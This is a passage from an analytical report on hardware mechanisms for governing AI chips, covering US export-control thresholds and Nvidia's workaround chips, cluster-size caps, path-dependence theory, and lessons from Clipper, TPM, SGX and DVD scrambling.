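The US export rule of October 2022 shows how a guess about workloads can fail. The rule restricted an AI chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Officials evidently assumed that training advanced models requires fast links, so a powerful chip with slow links would be less of a concern.

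Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's AI processing power but escaped the rule by reducing link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for the controls, removed link speed from the test, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to workarounds.

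The new test used processing performance and performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The density measure makes it harder to escape the rule by selling several small chips instead of a large one. Export Compliance Daily reports that the rule also created a lower tier for chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The agency said that chips below the old limits had still been useful for training advanced AI.

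The revision could not change the H800s already in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them over 56 days, or about 2.75 million chip-hours, and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the revision. The slower links did not prevent the training run, but DeepSeek's engineers had to schedule calculation and communication carefully so that they overlapped.

The new test also relied on a guess about how chips would be used. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just below both limits. It had 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for inference. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that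 matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. This brought link speed back into the controls 18 months after officials had removed it. That summer, the government agreed to grant licences for the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a reasonable defence for acting before it had all the answers. It argues in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that even a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. It expected unintended effects, so it let the 2022 rule take effect while the public was still commenting. The Bureau could correct its guess at the threshold in a year because the threshold was in a written rule, but the H800's slower links were in hardware and stayed slow after the rule changed.

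### A mining limiter that outlived its purpose

In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming chip that detected when it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved the mining speed. Miners were buying large numbers of chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep them available for gamers. It described the limiter as a secure check involving the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software through which a computer controls the chip.

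The following month, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. It issued a revised version in May 2021 and added the limiter to other models. By August, mining software developers had recovered about 70 per cent of full speed on the newer chips, and in May 2022 they found a way to recover all of it. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a method that needs no mining, which eliminated the workload the limiter targeted.

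*New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* cites Nvidia's limiter as evidence that chips can enforce rules on their own use. The limiter does show that a manufacturer can ship such a feature in a commercial product. But it recognised only one calculation, and it lost its purpose 19 months after release. This did little harm because Nvidia could revise or remove the limiter through software. A chip feature that recognised AI training by its present pattern of calculations could fail in the same way, and would be harder to correct if the pattern were built into the silicon.

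In one test, existing software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Its accuracy also falls when developers spread a training run across several cloud companies.

### What AI chips do now

Many governance features are based on the assumption that training very large models is the most important workload to control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

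Much of that went on research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, not on serving customers. But Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models took only a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same is true of the other leading developers, their final training runs use less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power (less than half of less than half). The true share would be smaller still, because these companies also use chips to serve customers.

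Inference may take a growing share of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and generate, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. With more inference, a model can also often solve harder problems without further training, by generating a long chain of reasoning or many possible answers.

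Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is training. A rule that limits training operations has to specify whether generating these attempts counts. If it doesn't count, a developer could do much of the training work outside the limit. If it does, the chip needs some way to distinguish these attempts from the answers that the same model gives to customers.

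Ansari describes other ways around a training limit. A developer could train a large model privately and use its outputs to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new tasks, typically uses less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training, so a threshold set for new models would rarely catch it. A developer could also split a run into pieces and report them as unrelated jobs. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, as much as 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each.

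These problems affect some metering designs more than others. A circuit that counts every operation will remain accurate if developers move from training to inference, although regulators may have to interpret the count differently. One that counts only what its designers regarded as training may miss much of the work. It is safer to put a general counter in silicon and leave the definition of training to software or the written rule. Even this may not be enough if a future agreement has to focus on inference or on later stages of training, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledge is possible. Ansari finds almost no research on how hardware could govern inference.

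### Caps on the size of a cluster

In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the "fixed set", a pod of chips with only slow connections to the outside. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) describes such limits as a milder alternative to denying buyers the chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a pod of 128 chips would have an outside connection fast enough for the text that goes in and out during inference, but too slow for gradients, the corrections to a model that chips share during training.

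The right speed limit depends on how often chips need to share corrections to a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. One proposal would limit connections outside a pod of chips to 1 gigabyte a second. Suppose two pods are training a model with 10 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 20 gigabytes and takes 20 seconds to send. If the pods exchange corrections after every five seconds of work, they spend 80 per cent of their time waiting, so the cap is very effective at slowing training.

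But developers have found ways to exchange corrections less often. The start-up that trained INTELLECT-1, a model of that size, across several continents exchanged them once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the 20-second transfer would take up less than 1 per cent of the training time. For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, each transfer would take about 22 minutes, and transfers would still take up more than a third of the training time unless the developer compressed the data or waited longer between exchanges.

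A cap could therefore slow the largest training runs, but how much depends on training methods that are still changing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite research that achieved comparable results with far less bandwidth. They call the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable" and would use them only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing. It is still unclear whether models trained over slow links can keep up with the best ones. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent leading training runs without harming legitimate scientific work.

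Reinforcement learning could weaken the cap further. Separate pods can each generate attempts and send them back as text, which the cap allows. The developer would still have to send the updated model to each pod, so a regulator might need different limits for incoming and outgoing data.

The number of chips in a pod is another guess. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed would take about three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI rates one of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips as equal to about 2.5 H100s, so a pod of 128 of these Blackwell chips would take 15 months. Another improvement of the same size would reduce this to six months. A limit on the number of chips therefore weakens with every generation of chips, even if everyone complies.

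Fixed groups are also hard to maintain. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If a chip fails in a group that accepts no new members, the owner can't simply replace it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that any limit would have to allow for regular replacements. But someone would then have to hold a key for authorising replacements, and might be able to use it to enlarge the group.

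### What almost every regime needs

Designers can start work without complete knowledge. Whatever the regime, an authority will probably need to know which chip it is dealing with and whether that chip is running genuine firmware. Location checks, licences and metering all depend on a secure identity and signed firmware. CNAS therefore proposes a security module as a shared base, which would block the chip if its firmware is invalid or out of date. Governments could require the module now and decide later which features to use. Scher and Thiergart also argue that early work would be useful even if no treaty followed, because many of the same mechanisms can verify compliance with domestic rules.

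A secure chip identity is the strongest counterexample to the claim that every design made now depends on bad guesses. It is useful against smugglers and treaty violators, whether the chip is used to train a model or run one. Cloud customers also want it, so manufacturers can recover some of the cost.

Even so, the shared base favors some regimes over others. An outside party can trust a chip's identity only if it trusts whoever certified the key, which is currently the manufacturer. That may be acceptable to an American regulator but not to a rival government. Blocking chips with out-of-date firmware also gives considerable power to whoever signs the updates. Chip companies can reasonably commit early to a secure identity and signed firmware, but they should leave room for other parties to certify the identity and approve the updates.

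Designers should use the checklist below to write down the guesses in the rest of a design before they choose a mechanism. Regulators can then watch for the evidence in the last column.

| Unknown | What the design may assume | What would show the assumption wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regime: keys | One government or company can control the feature | A rival government has to rely on it |
| Regime: data | The authority may see detailed usage records | Owners or treaty partners refuse to share them |
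| Regime: inspections | Someone can examine the chips for signs of tampering | Chips move to a country that refuses access |
| Adversary: openness | Owners will stop cheating if others can detect it | An owner openly removes or disables the feature |
| Adversary: scale | An attacker has to defeat each chip separately | One flaw or stolen key works on every chip |
| Workloads: type of job | Large training runs are the main thing to control | Models gain more from inference, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
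| Workloads: links | Leading models need fast connections between all their chips | A developer trains a leading model over slow links |
| Workloads: chip count | The number of chips is a good measure of computing power | A new generation does much more work per chip |

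## Judge whether a poor first choice would persist

Some of the guesses in that checklist will turn out to be wrong. A wrong guess does little harm if everyone can drop it soon after they notice, so the next step is to judge whether they could. Economists study this question as path dependence, which means that today's outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as the current merits of the options. They can explain well how a poor design can persist, but they disagree about how often it happens.

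### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a revised version in 1989. People arrive one at a time and choose between two designs, A and B. Each person's payoff is the value of the design itself to that person, plus a benefit *r* for every earlier adopter of the same design. This benefit arises because engineers improve a design as they gain experience with it, or because its users can share equipment and skills.

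A newcomer who prefers A by a margin *d* will still choose B if B leads by more than *d*/*r* adopters. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 0.5, that threshold is 20. When B is 21 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 10.5 to the newcomer (21 × 0.5), which is more than the 10 lost by not choosing A. People who prefer B choose it anyway, so from then on everyone chooses B and its lead keeps growing.

Luck can produce such a lead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. If half the newcomers prefer one design by 10, half prefer the other by 10, and they arrive in random order, one design will get 21 adopters ahead after an average of 441 have arrived (21 × 21). Each design starts with an even chance of getting that far ahead first, but one that gets 10 adopters ahead has a 74 per cent chance (31/42).

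The subsidy needed to reverse the outcome rises with the lead. When B is 22 ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to get a person who prefers A to choose it. When B is 100 ahead, the same person needs a subsidy of more than 40 (100 × 0.5 − 10).

Arthur thinks lock-in most often begins with a sensible choice that becomes a poor one when conditions change, and gives the narrow gauge of British railways as an example. This is also the main worry about chip governance. If the first 21 adopters choose A because it suits an export control, later adopters who need B for a treaty will still choose A, even though they would otherwise prefer B by 10.

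The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that newcomers can't wait, that they ignore what others may do later, and that nobody owns either design. The benefit of a large following may also level off, and Arthur accepts that both designs can then survive. In the example, if that benefit never exceeded 8, nobody with a preference of 10 would switch.

### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. In the early 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival companies were already developing machines without these arms. But later that decade typists learned a touch-typing method for QWERTY. Employers then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new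 typists learned the keyboard that most employers had. By 1905 the main makers of the rival machines were offering QWERTY too.

David attributes QWERTY's persistence to three conditions. Typists' skills had to match their machines, a keyboard became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily unlearn the layout they knew. Building a typewriter with any layout was also becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists' existing skills.

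David considers QWERTY the wrong choice. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes the Navy experiments as biased at best. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, eight experienced typists typed common letter pairs on both keyboards and were 4 per cent faster on Dvorak's. With that gain, a typist would need 2,500 hours of typing to recover the time spent on 100 hours of retraining. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem of 1873.

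Laboratory evidence also supports the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. But an experiment can't easily reproduce decades of investment in skills and equipment. QWERTY is good evidence that an early choice can last more than a century, but not that it does much harm.

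### When persistence counts as a failure

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*:

- **First degree:** an early choice lasts but does no harm. Two message formats for location checks might be equally good, for example, and regulators might keep whichever they chose first.
- **Second degree:** the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
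- **Third degree:** people know of a better choice that is worth the cost of switching, or knew of one at the time, but do not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a failure, because only then could anyone have done better with the knowledge they had. They include the cost of organising a switch in the switching cost, the total cost of replacing one design with another. Suppose replacing a chip feature costs $90 million and would benefit ten companies by $15 million each. No company will pay for it alone. If a regulator can organise the switch for $20 million, the total cost is $110 million, less than the $150 million benefit, so keeping the old feature is a third-degree error. If organising it costs $80 million, the total rises to $170 million and the companies are better off keeping the old feature.

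This test is demanding because whenever a poor design persists, a sceptic can say that replacing it must have cost too much. But Liebowitz and Margolis also explain why such errors should be rare in markets. If a better design has an owner, the owner can subsidise early adopters and recover the money later. Sony's Betamax video recorder reached the American market about two years before VHS, but VHS tapes could record for longer, and the companies behind VHS recruited partners to sell it. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one.

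A premature chip design is hard to classify as a second-degree or third-degree error. If a company builds in a limit on link speed and developers then find a way to train models over slow links, the company has made a second-degree error. But if its designers knew they were guessing and could have made the limit adjustable at little cost, making it permanent was a third-degree error, even though nobody knew which way the guess would fail. The objection to premature designs is therefore strongest when designers have an inexpensive alternative to a permanent limit.

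Sometimes people want an arrangement to be hard to change. Liebowitz and Margolis cite economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that politicians may deliberately make arrangements this way to hold each other to a bargain. Governments might want the same from a treaty on AI chips, since a limit that one side could easily remove would give the other little assurance. But they could make the commitment hard to abandon while leaving engineers free to replace the mechanism that checks compliance.

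### Nuclear reactors and government support

A government can by itself give one design an early lead. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early and developed them heavily for submarines. Light water therefore had a long head start when a civilian market emerged, and it was well established by the time its rivals were ready to compete.

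In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*. The article, like Cowan, attributes the choice of light water instead mainly to factors outside the technology.

It is harder to establish whether the world chose the wrong reactor. Cowan treats light water as inferior, but its rivals were never developed or used as much. Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same problem about electric cars. Supporters of these cars argue that a century of investment would have made them better than petrol cars, but nobody can test that claim. The reactor case is therefore stronger evidence of how government support can decide a competition than of how much was lost.

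Liebowitz and Margolis describe another reason for lock-in, from a later model of Cowan's. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about it, so people keep choosing the one they know. This weakens the argument that only use reveals a design's faults. If every exported chip uses the same location check, engineers will learn a lot about that check but almost nothing about the alternatives. Governments that want to learn from early deployment should therefore pay for trials of more than one design.

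Close ties between governments and producers can also prolong a poor choice. *Entrapment in large technology systems* examines THORP, a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and argues that such ties can stop markets and democratic processes from working properly. It accepts that large projects need firm commitments from investors and politicians, but recommends much more attention to keeping decisions reversible.

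### What would make a chip feature harder to replace

The procedures built around a chip governance feature may outlast the chips. Manufacturers design new chips every year or two, so they might adapt each one to the regulator's existing servers and forms, much as typewriter companies adapted their machines to the keyboard layout typists already knew. The first feature's advantage could also grow over time.

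**Verification servers** cost less per chip as more chips use them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is $25 to $125 per chip if 100,000 chips use them. If the same servers could handle a million chips, the annual cost per chip would fall to between $2.50 and $12.50. A new design would lack this advantage, but the difference is small compared with the price of an AI chip, so servers alone are unlikely to cause lock-in.

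**Certified tools** may matter more. Once a laboratory has approved the firmware, test equipment and server software for one feature, a competing feature has to go through approval from the beginning. Agreement among regulators adds to the first feature's advantage. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it. An attestation format is similarly more useful when more governments accept it.

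**Trained inspectors** and their procedures are also slow to replace. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting equipment. An export agency that built its databases, forms and training around location reports would have to rebuild much of this if it switched to usage metering.

**Export privileges** could have the strongest effect because they can be worth far more than a governance feature costs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests rewarding manufacturers with wider market access if they build in governance features, and subsidising the first governed chips in public services such as health and education. It predicts that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of requirements. These incentives would speed up adoption but also give a company good reason to oppose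 any replacement that its competitors could supply sooner.

**Firms that sell compliance** have a similar interest. In June 2026, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders to support the bill on tracking AI chips, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state news report based on NBC News. They argued that more reliable verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals, and acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop location-tracking technology. A legal requirement for location tracking would give them more money and more reason to defend the requirement, even if their arguments are right.

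### Where the theory fits chips badly

Arthur's model has many small adopters, none of whom can change the outcome alone. There may be fewer than 21 companies that design leading AI chips, and Nvidia's choice would cover most of the market. This concentration makes a poor choice easier to reverse, because a regulator can meet with all the important companies together. But it also means a single decision can give one design an overwhelming lead before anyone has tried an alternative. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, which could make a later switch harder to organise.

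Buyers also choose chips for their speed and software, not for how well a governance feature works, and a buyer who plans to break the rules would prefer a feature that doesn't work. VHS could overcome Betamax's lead because customers wanted longer recordings and would pay for them. Chip buyers wouldn't reward a company for inventing a better way to catch smugglers, since the benefit goes mainly to governments. We therefore can't rely on the market to replace a weak feature, although it may well replace one that makes chips slow or unreliable.

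The largest difference from Arthur's model is that a legal mandate can both create and end a lead. In the model, a small subsidy cannot overcome a large lead, but a government that bans sales of chips without design B can make every company switch at once. For example, US officials removed the reason for the H800's slow links with one rule change when they dropped the link-speed test. A design required by treaty would be harder to replace because no single government could order the switch.

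Liebowitz and Margolis's findings are also less reassuring when a design is mandated, because their evidence comes from markets, where someone can usually profit by correcting a mistake. An official who replaces a failed feature gets no share of the savings and may have to admit an error. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say that claims of lock-in to inferior choices lack empirical support in private markets, but concede that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

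The claim that early choices attract investment and legal force is therefore plausible, but it applies more to some parts of a design than others. Lock-in is least likely for a circuit that one company builds into its chips under one government's rules. It is much more likely for a format or procedure that several governments share, because a government that wanted to change it would have to persuade the others.

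### Signs that lock-in is forming

Regulators can look for the signs below while switching designs is still fairly easy. Each sign can have a harmless explanation, so one alone is a reason to investigate, and several together are a reason to delay further commitments.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rule names a single method instead of the result it wants | Laws, export licences and technical standards | Only one method works so far |
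| New chips carry an old feature only for compatibility | Chip specifications | Regulators are partway through a planned changeover |
| An authority accepts evidence in only one format | Agency guidance and server specifications | The programme is a small trial |
| A company's market access depends on one feature | Terms of export licences | The arrangement has an end date |
| Firms that sell compliance oppose alternatives | Letters to lawmakers and responses to consultations | The alternatives are less secure |
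| Nobody pays to test alternatives | Research budgets and government purchasing | Earlier tests ruled them out |
| A feature has a known flaw and an affordable replacement, but no date for the switch | Security notices and agency plans | The replacement needs more testing |

The last sign is the most serious because it comes closest to a third-degree error.

The bill on chip tracking does not show the first sign. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and location pings. But a single method could become dominant if the department approved only that one, or if manufacturers all found the same one cheapest. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia representatives worked with Congressman Foster on the technical questions, so the company may considerably influence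 which methods officials consider practical. Officials need that expertise, but they should also seek it from companies and researchers who would build the feature differently.

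## Compare the design with earlier security hardware

Keyboards and reactors never had to resist attackers, so earlier security hardware is a better test of whether designs based on wrong guesses stay in use after people discover the mistakes. Some designs stayed in use for a decade after researchers found a serious weakness. But the best-known failure, the US government's Clipper chip, disappeared within about three years.

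### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let police with a court order listen in. The manufacturer, Mykotronx, gave each chip a permanent secret key. Two government departments would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. Each call began with a short block of data containing that call's encrypted key. Police could intercept the block, request the two halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call. The cipher, Skipjack, was also fixed in the chip, and the National Security Agency (NSA) kept it secret. The US standards agency, NIST, made the design a federal standard in February 1994 with its *Escrowed Encryption Standard*.

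The government assumed that buyers would accept escrow in return for strong encryption. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials hoped this would reduce demand for products the police could not decrypt. Export rules also gave them leverage, because the US restricted strong encryption as a munition but would exempt Clipper. In 1992, AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device with an ordinary cipher. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up the escrow plan in response. AT&T then recalled its original model and switched to Clipper, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices.

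In 1994, Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. The chip would not decrypt a call unless an accompanying block of data passed a check, but the check was so short that a modified device could find a false block that passed by trial and error. The device could then make encrypted calls to ordinary Clipper users while giving the police nothing useful. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic objective and noted that its use was voluntary.

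The guess about buyers did more damage. AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its devices by early 1996, and some of those did not contain Clipper. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* puts the price of a programmed chip at $26, but AT&T's device cost over $1,000 when software encryption was becoming almost free. The government was the only major customer, and *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

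The chip was defunct by 1996, but the government kept pursuing escrow. In July 1996, the White House proposed that private companies hold the keys instead. In October, it offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery, a revised form of escrow. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to work on key recovery. But the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support escrow in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on escrow and relaxed the export rules.

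The flaw Blaze found probably mattered less than the fear of losing foreign customers. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, and all but one thought industry had considerable influence on the outcome. The group was small, however, and was recalling events from more than 20 years earlier. One of them, former NSA lawyer Stewart Baker, said nobody had looked closely at whether escrow would drive customers away. But foreign governments were unwilling to accept escrow, and American companies could use that as an argument against it.

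CSIS draws a parallel with the Chip Security Act. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. A design can therefore cause distrust abroad before any law requires it.

### Why Clipper locked nobody in

The Clipper chip had many of the advantages that are supposed to make an early design permanent. Its main parts were in silicon, a federal standard described it, the government bought it in bulk, and companies that adopted it could export more freely. It still failed, which counts against the simple claim that fixing a design early entrenches it.

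Buyers could easily avoid Clipper. The government could not force private companies to use it without new legislation, and buyers could use encryption software instead. AT&T's devices also selected a shared cipher at the start of each call. Some models contained several ciphers, so their owners could stop using Clipper and still call other users.

Demand was much higher from a buyer that could order its staff to use the technology. The NSA asked for bids on 750,000 Fortezza cards, which used the same cipher and escrow system to protect Defense Department messages. AT&T had sold at most one-fiftieth as many telephone devices. The AI chip market may be closer to this case than to the market for secure telephones, because a company that dislikes a feature in Nvidia's chips has few equally good alternatives, and a mandate would leave it with even fewer.

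In 1996, the National Research Council gave four reasons why it was too early to promote escrow aggressively:

- Nobody had experience of running it on a large scale.
- Criminals with the most to hide would use something else.
- Communications technology was changing quickly.
- Nobody knew how the market would respond.

It recommended that the government try escrow on its own communications first. It also reported critics' fears that even a voluntary system would create organisations and procedures that a later government could use to impose stricter rules. Most of this applies to AI chips, although smugglers who want Nvidia's chips cannot switch to an ungoverned product as easily as criminals could switch ciphers.

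The export rules did more lasting harm than the chip. Jarvis and Martin note that manufacturers often sold the same weak encryption at home and abroad to avoid making two versions. The written rules were easy to change, but web software kept its weak "export" settings after the government relaxed them. In 2015, 15 years later, researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use those settings.

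The formal Clipper standard lasted just as long. NIST withdrew it in October 2015, after explaining in its *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015) that the government no longer approved Skipjack for protecting sensitive information. Hardly anyone used the standard by then, which shows that a standard can formally remain in force without locking anyone in.

### The Trusted Platform Module

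A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that stores a computer's keys and records which software it loads at start-up. *History of the TPM* describes TPMs as nearly ubiquitous in commercial PCs and servers. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body responsible for them, formed in 2003 and published version 1.2 of the design that year. That version used RSA for encryption and signatures and SHA-1 for hashes.

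The TPM's designers assumed that SHA-1 would remain good enough and left little room for a longer hash. One of them, Dave Challener, recalls in Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that they fitted the necessary data into a single RSA encryption with only three bits to spare. The stronger SHA-256 produces a hash 12 bytes longer than SHA-1's, so switching to it would presumably have required a new layout.

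In 2005, cryptographers published a method of finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash in far fewer steps than a hash of that length should require, which could help an attacker substitute one signed file for another. Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* found that Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) were mostly safe because they usually added fresh random values before hashing, although one signing command was an exception. The wrong guess about SHA-1 therefore did little immediate harm, but it also created little urgency to replace the hash, and TPM version 1.2 became an international standard in 2009.

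TPM 2.0 became the international standard in 2015. Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* describes the main improvement in this version as "algorithm agility", the ability to add new algorithms as needed. Microsoft likewise said this agility would make migration easier when someone found a major weakness. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* required version 2.0 in new Windows PC models from July 2016, 11 years after the attack, but not in existing models or computers people already owned.

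Both versions stayed in use for years. On Dell's commercial computers, Windows 7 worked with version 1.2 but not 2.0, while Windows 10 worked with either, according to *TPM 1.2 versus TPM 2.0*. Dell also lists BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption program, as compatible with both. Windows 8 supported version 2.0 when it launched, but only with SHA-1, so some owners had adaptable hardware that still used the old algorithm. Microsoft made version 2.0 a standard requirement for running Windows itself only in 2021, with Windows 11.

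Because many companies made TPMs, changes were slow to arrange. In the early days, five or six competing companies had different ways of connecting a TPM to a computer, and getting them to agree was one designer's biggest challenge. But the variety also limited the damage from mistakes. In 2017, researchers found that chips from Infineon, including many TPMs, generated weak keys. Other companies' TPMs did not have the flaw, and Infineon issued new firmware.

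The experience also partly supports the argument that engineers learn by deploying. Another designer, Dave Grawrock, says of the early work, "we didn't know what we were building". Version 2.0 replaced several inconsistent ways of controlling access to keys with one, and users' experience with the first version helped show why that mattered.

But wide deployment did not create the institutions needed to make full use of the modules. A TPM can sign a report of what software a computer loaded, a process called attestation, but to check the report an outsider needs a reliable list of what the computer should have loaded. Nobody built and maintained such lists on a large scale for ordinary PCs. A government that required attestation in AI chips would have the same problem without an organisation to keep the lists and respond to failed checks.

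### Intel's SGX enclaves

In 2015, Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in its processors for personal computers. SGX creates enclaves whose memory even the computer's operating system cannot read. Intel built the basic circuits and some keys permanently into each processor, but it could change part of the security system after sale by updating the microcode, the processor's low-level instructions.

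One important use of SGX enclaves was protecting films from the computer's owner. An enclave on a home PC would usually contain only a few valuable secrets, and the owner would not be sharing the processor with strangers. Cloud companies then adopted SGX for servers where many customers' programs could run on the same processor. This gave attackers more ways to observe an enclave indirectly, for example through its effect on shared memory caches.

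Researchers published the first such attacks in 2017. In January 2018, another group privately told Intel about Foreshadow, an attack that could read an enclave's memory. Intel had microcode fixes ready when the researchers published the attack seven months later. Intel could also make the processor's attestation show whether the owner had installed the fix, so an outside service could refuse to trust a machine without it.

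That is much faster than replacing a TPM algorithm, but updates were not always enough. In 2022, researchers found that some vulnerable machines still passed attestation months after a flaw became public. PC makers needed time to distribute updates, and rejecting every outdated machine immediately would have cut off lawful users. In March 2026, a researcher extracted a root key from an older line of Intel's client processors. Intel cannot replace that key because it is stored in the chip's fuses.

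Intel dropped SGX from its mainstream client processors in 2021, with the 11th and 12th generations of its Core chips. Low demand was probably as important a reason as security, since few PC programs used enclaves and programmers had to divide their software into protected and unprotected parts. Ultra HD Blu-ray players did use enclaves. CyberLink's PowerDVD needed SGX to play protected discs on a PC, so customers who bought a newer Intel processor could no longer play them. CyberLink could not fix this with a software update because the film companies' security rules required hardware that the new processors lacked.

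Intel kept SGX in its server line, and the server processors it launched in 2021 supported enclaves of up to 512 gigabytes, compared with an early limit of about 128 megabytes. The messaging service Signal could therefore keep using SGX on its servers to help people find their contacts without revealing their address books. Later research, including the 2025 findings on server enclaves, exposed further weaknesses in this kind of hardware, but cloud customers still valued the protection.

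SGX shows the risk of depending on one manufacturer. Intel could issue fixes quickly because it controlled the design, but it could also end a feature that other companies needed. A regulator that relied on one chip company's voluntary location check could lose that check with the next product launch, as CyberLink lost SGX. The regulator could require the company to keep the check, but that would make it harder to drop if the design turned out to be poor.

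### DVD scrambling and HDCP

The film and electronics industries made the Content Scramble System (CSS) a fixed part of the DVD format in 1996. Each disc contained encrypted video, and each licensed player contained a secret key to decrypt it. The system used short, 40-bit keys. Its designers assumed that manufacturers would keep these keys secret and that few people would try to work them out.

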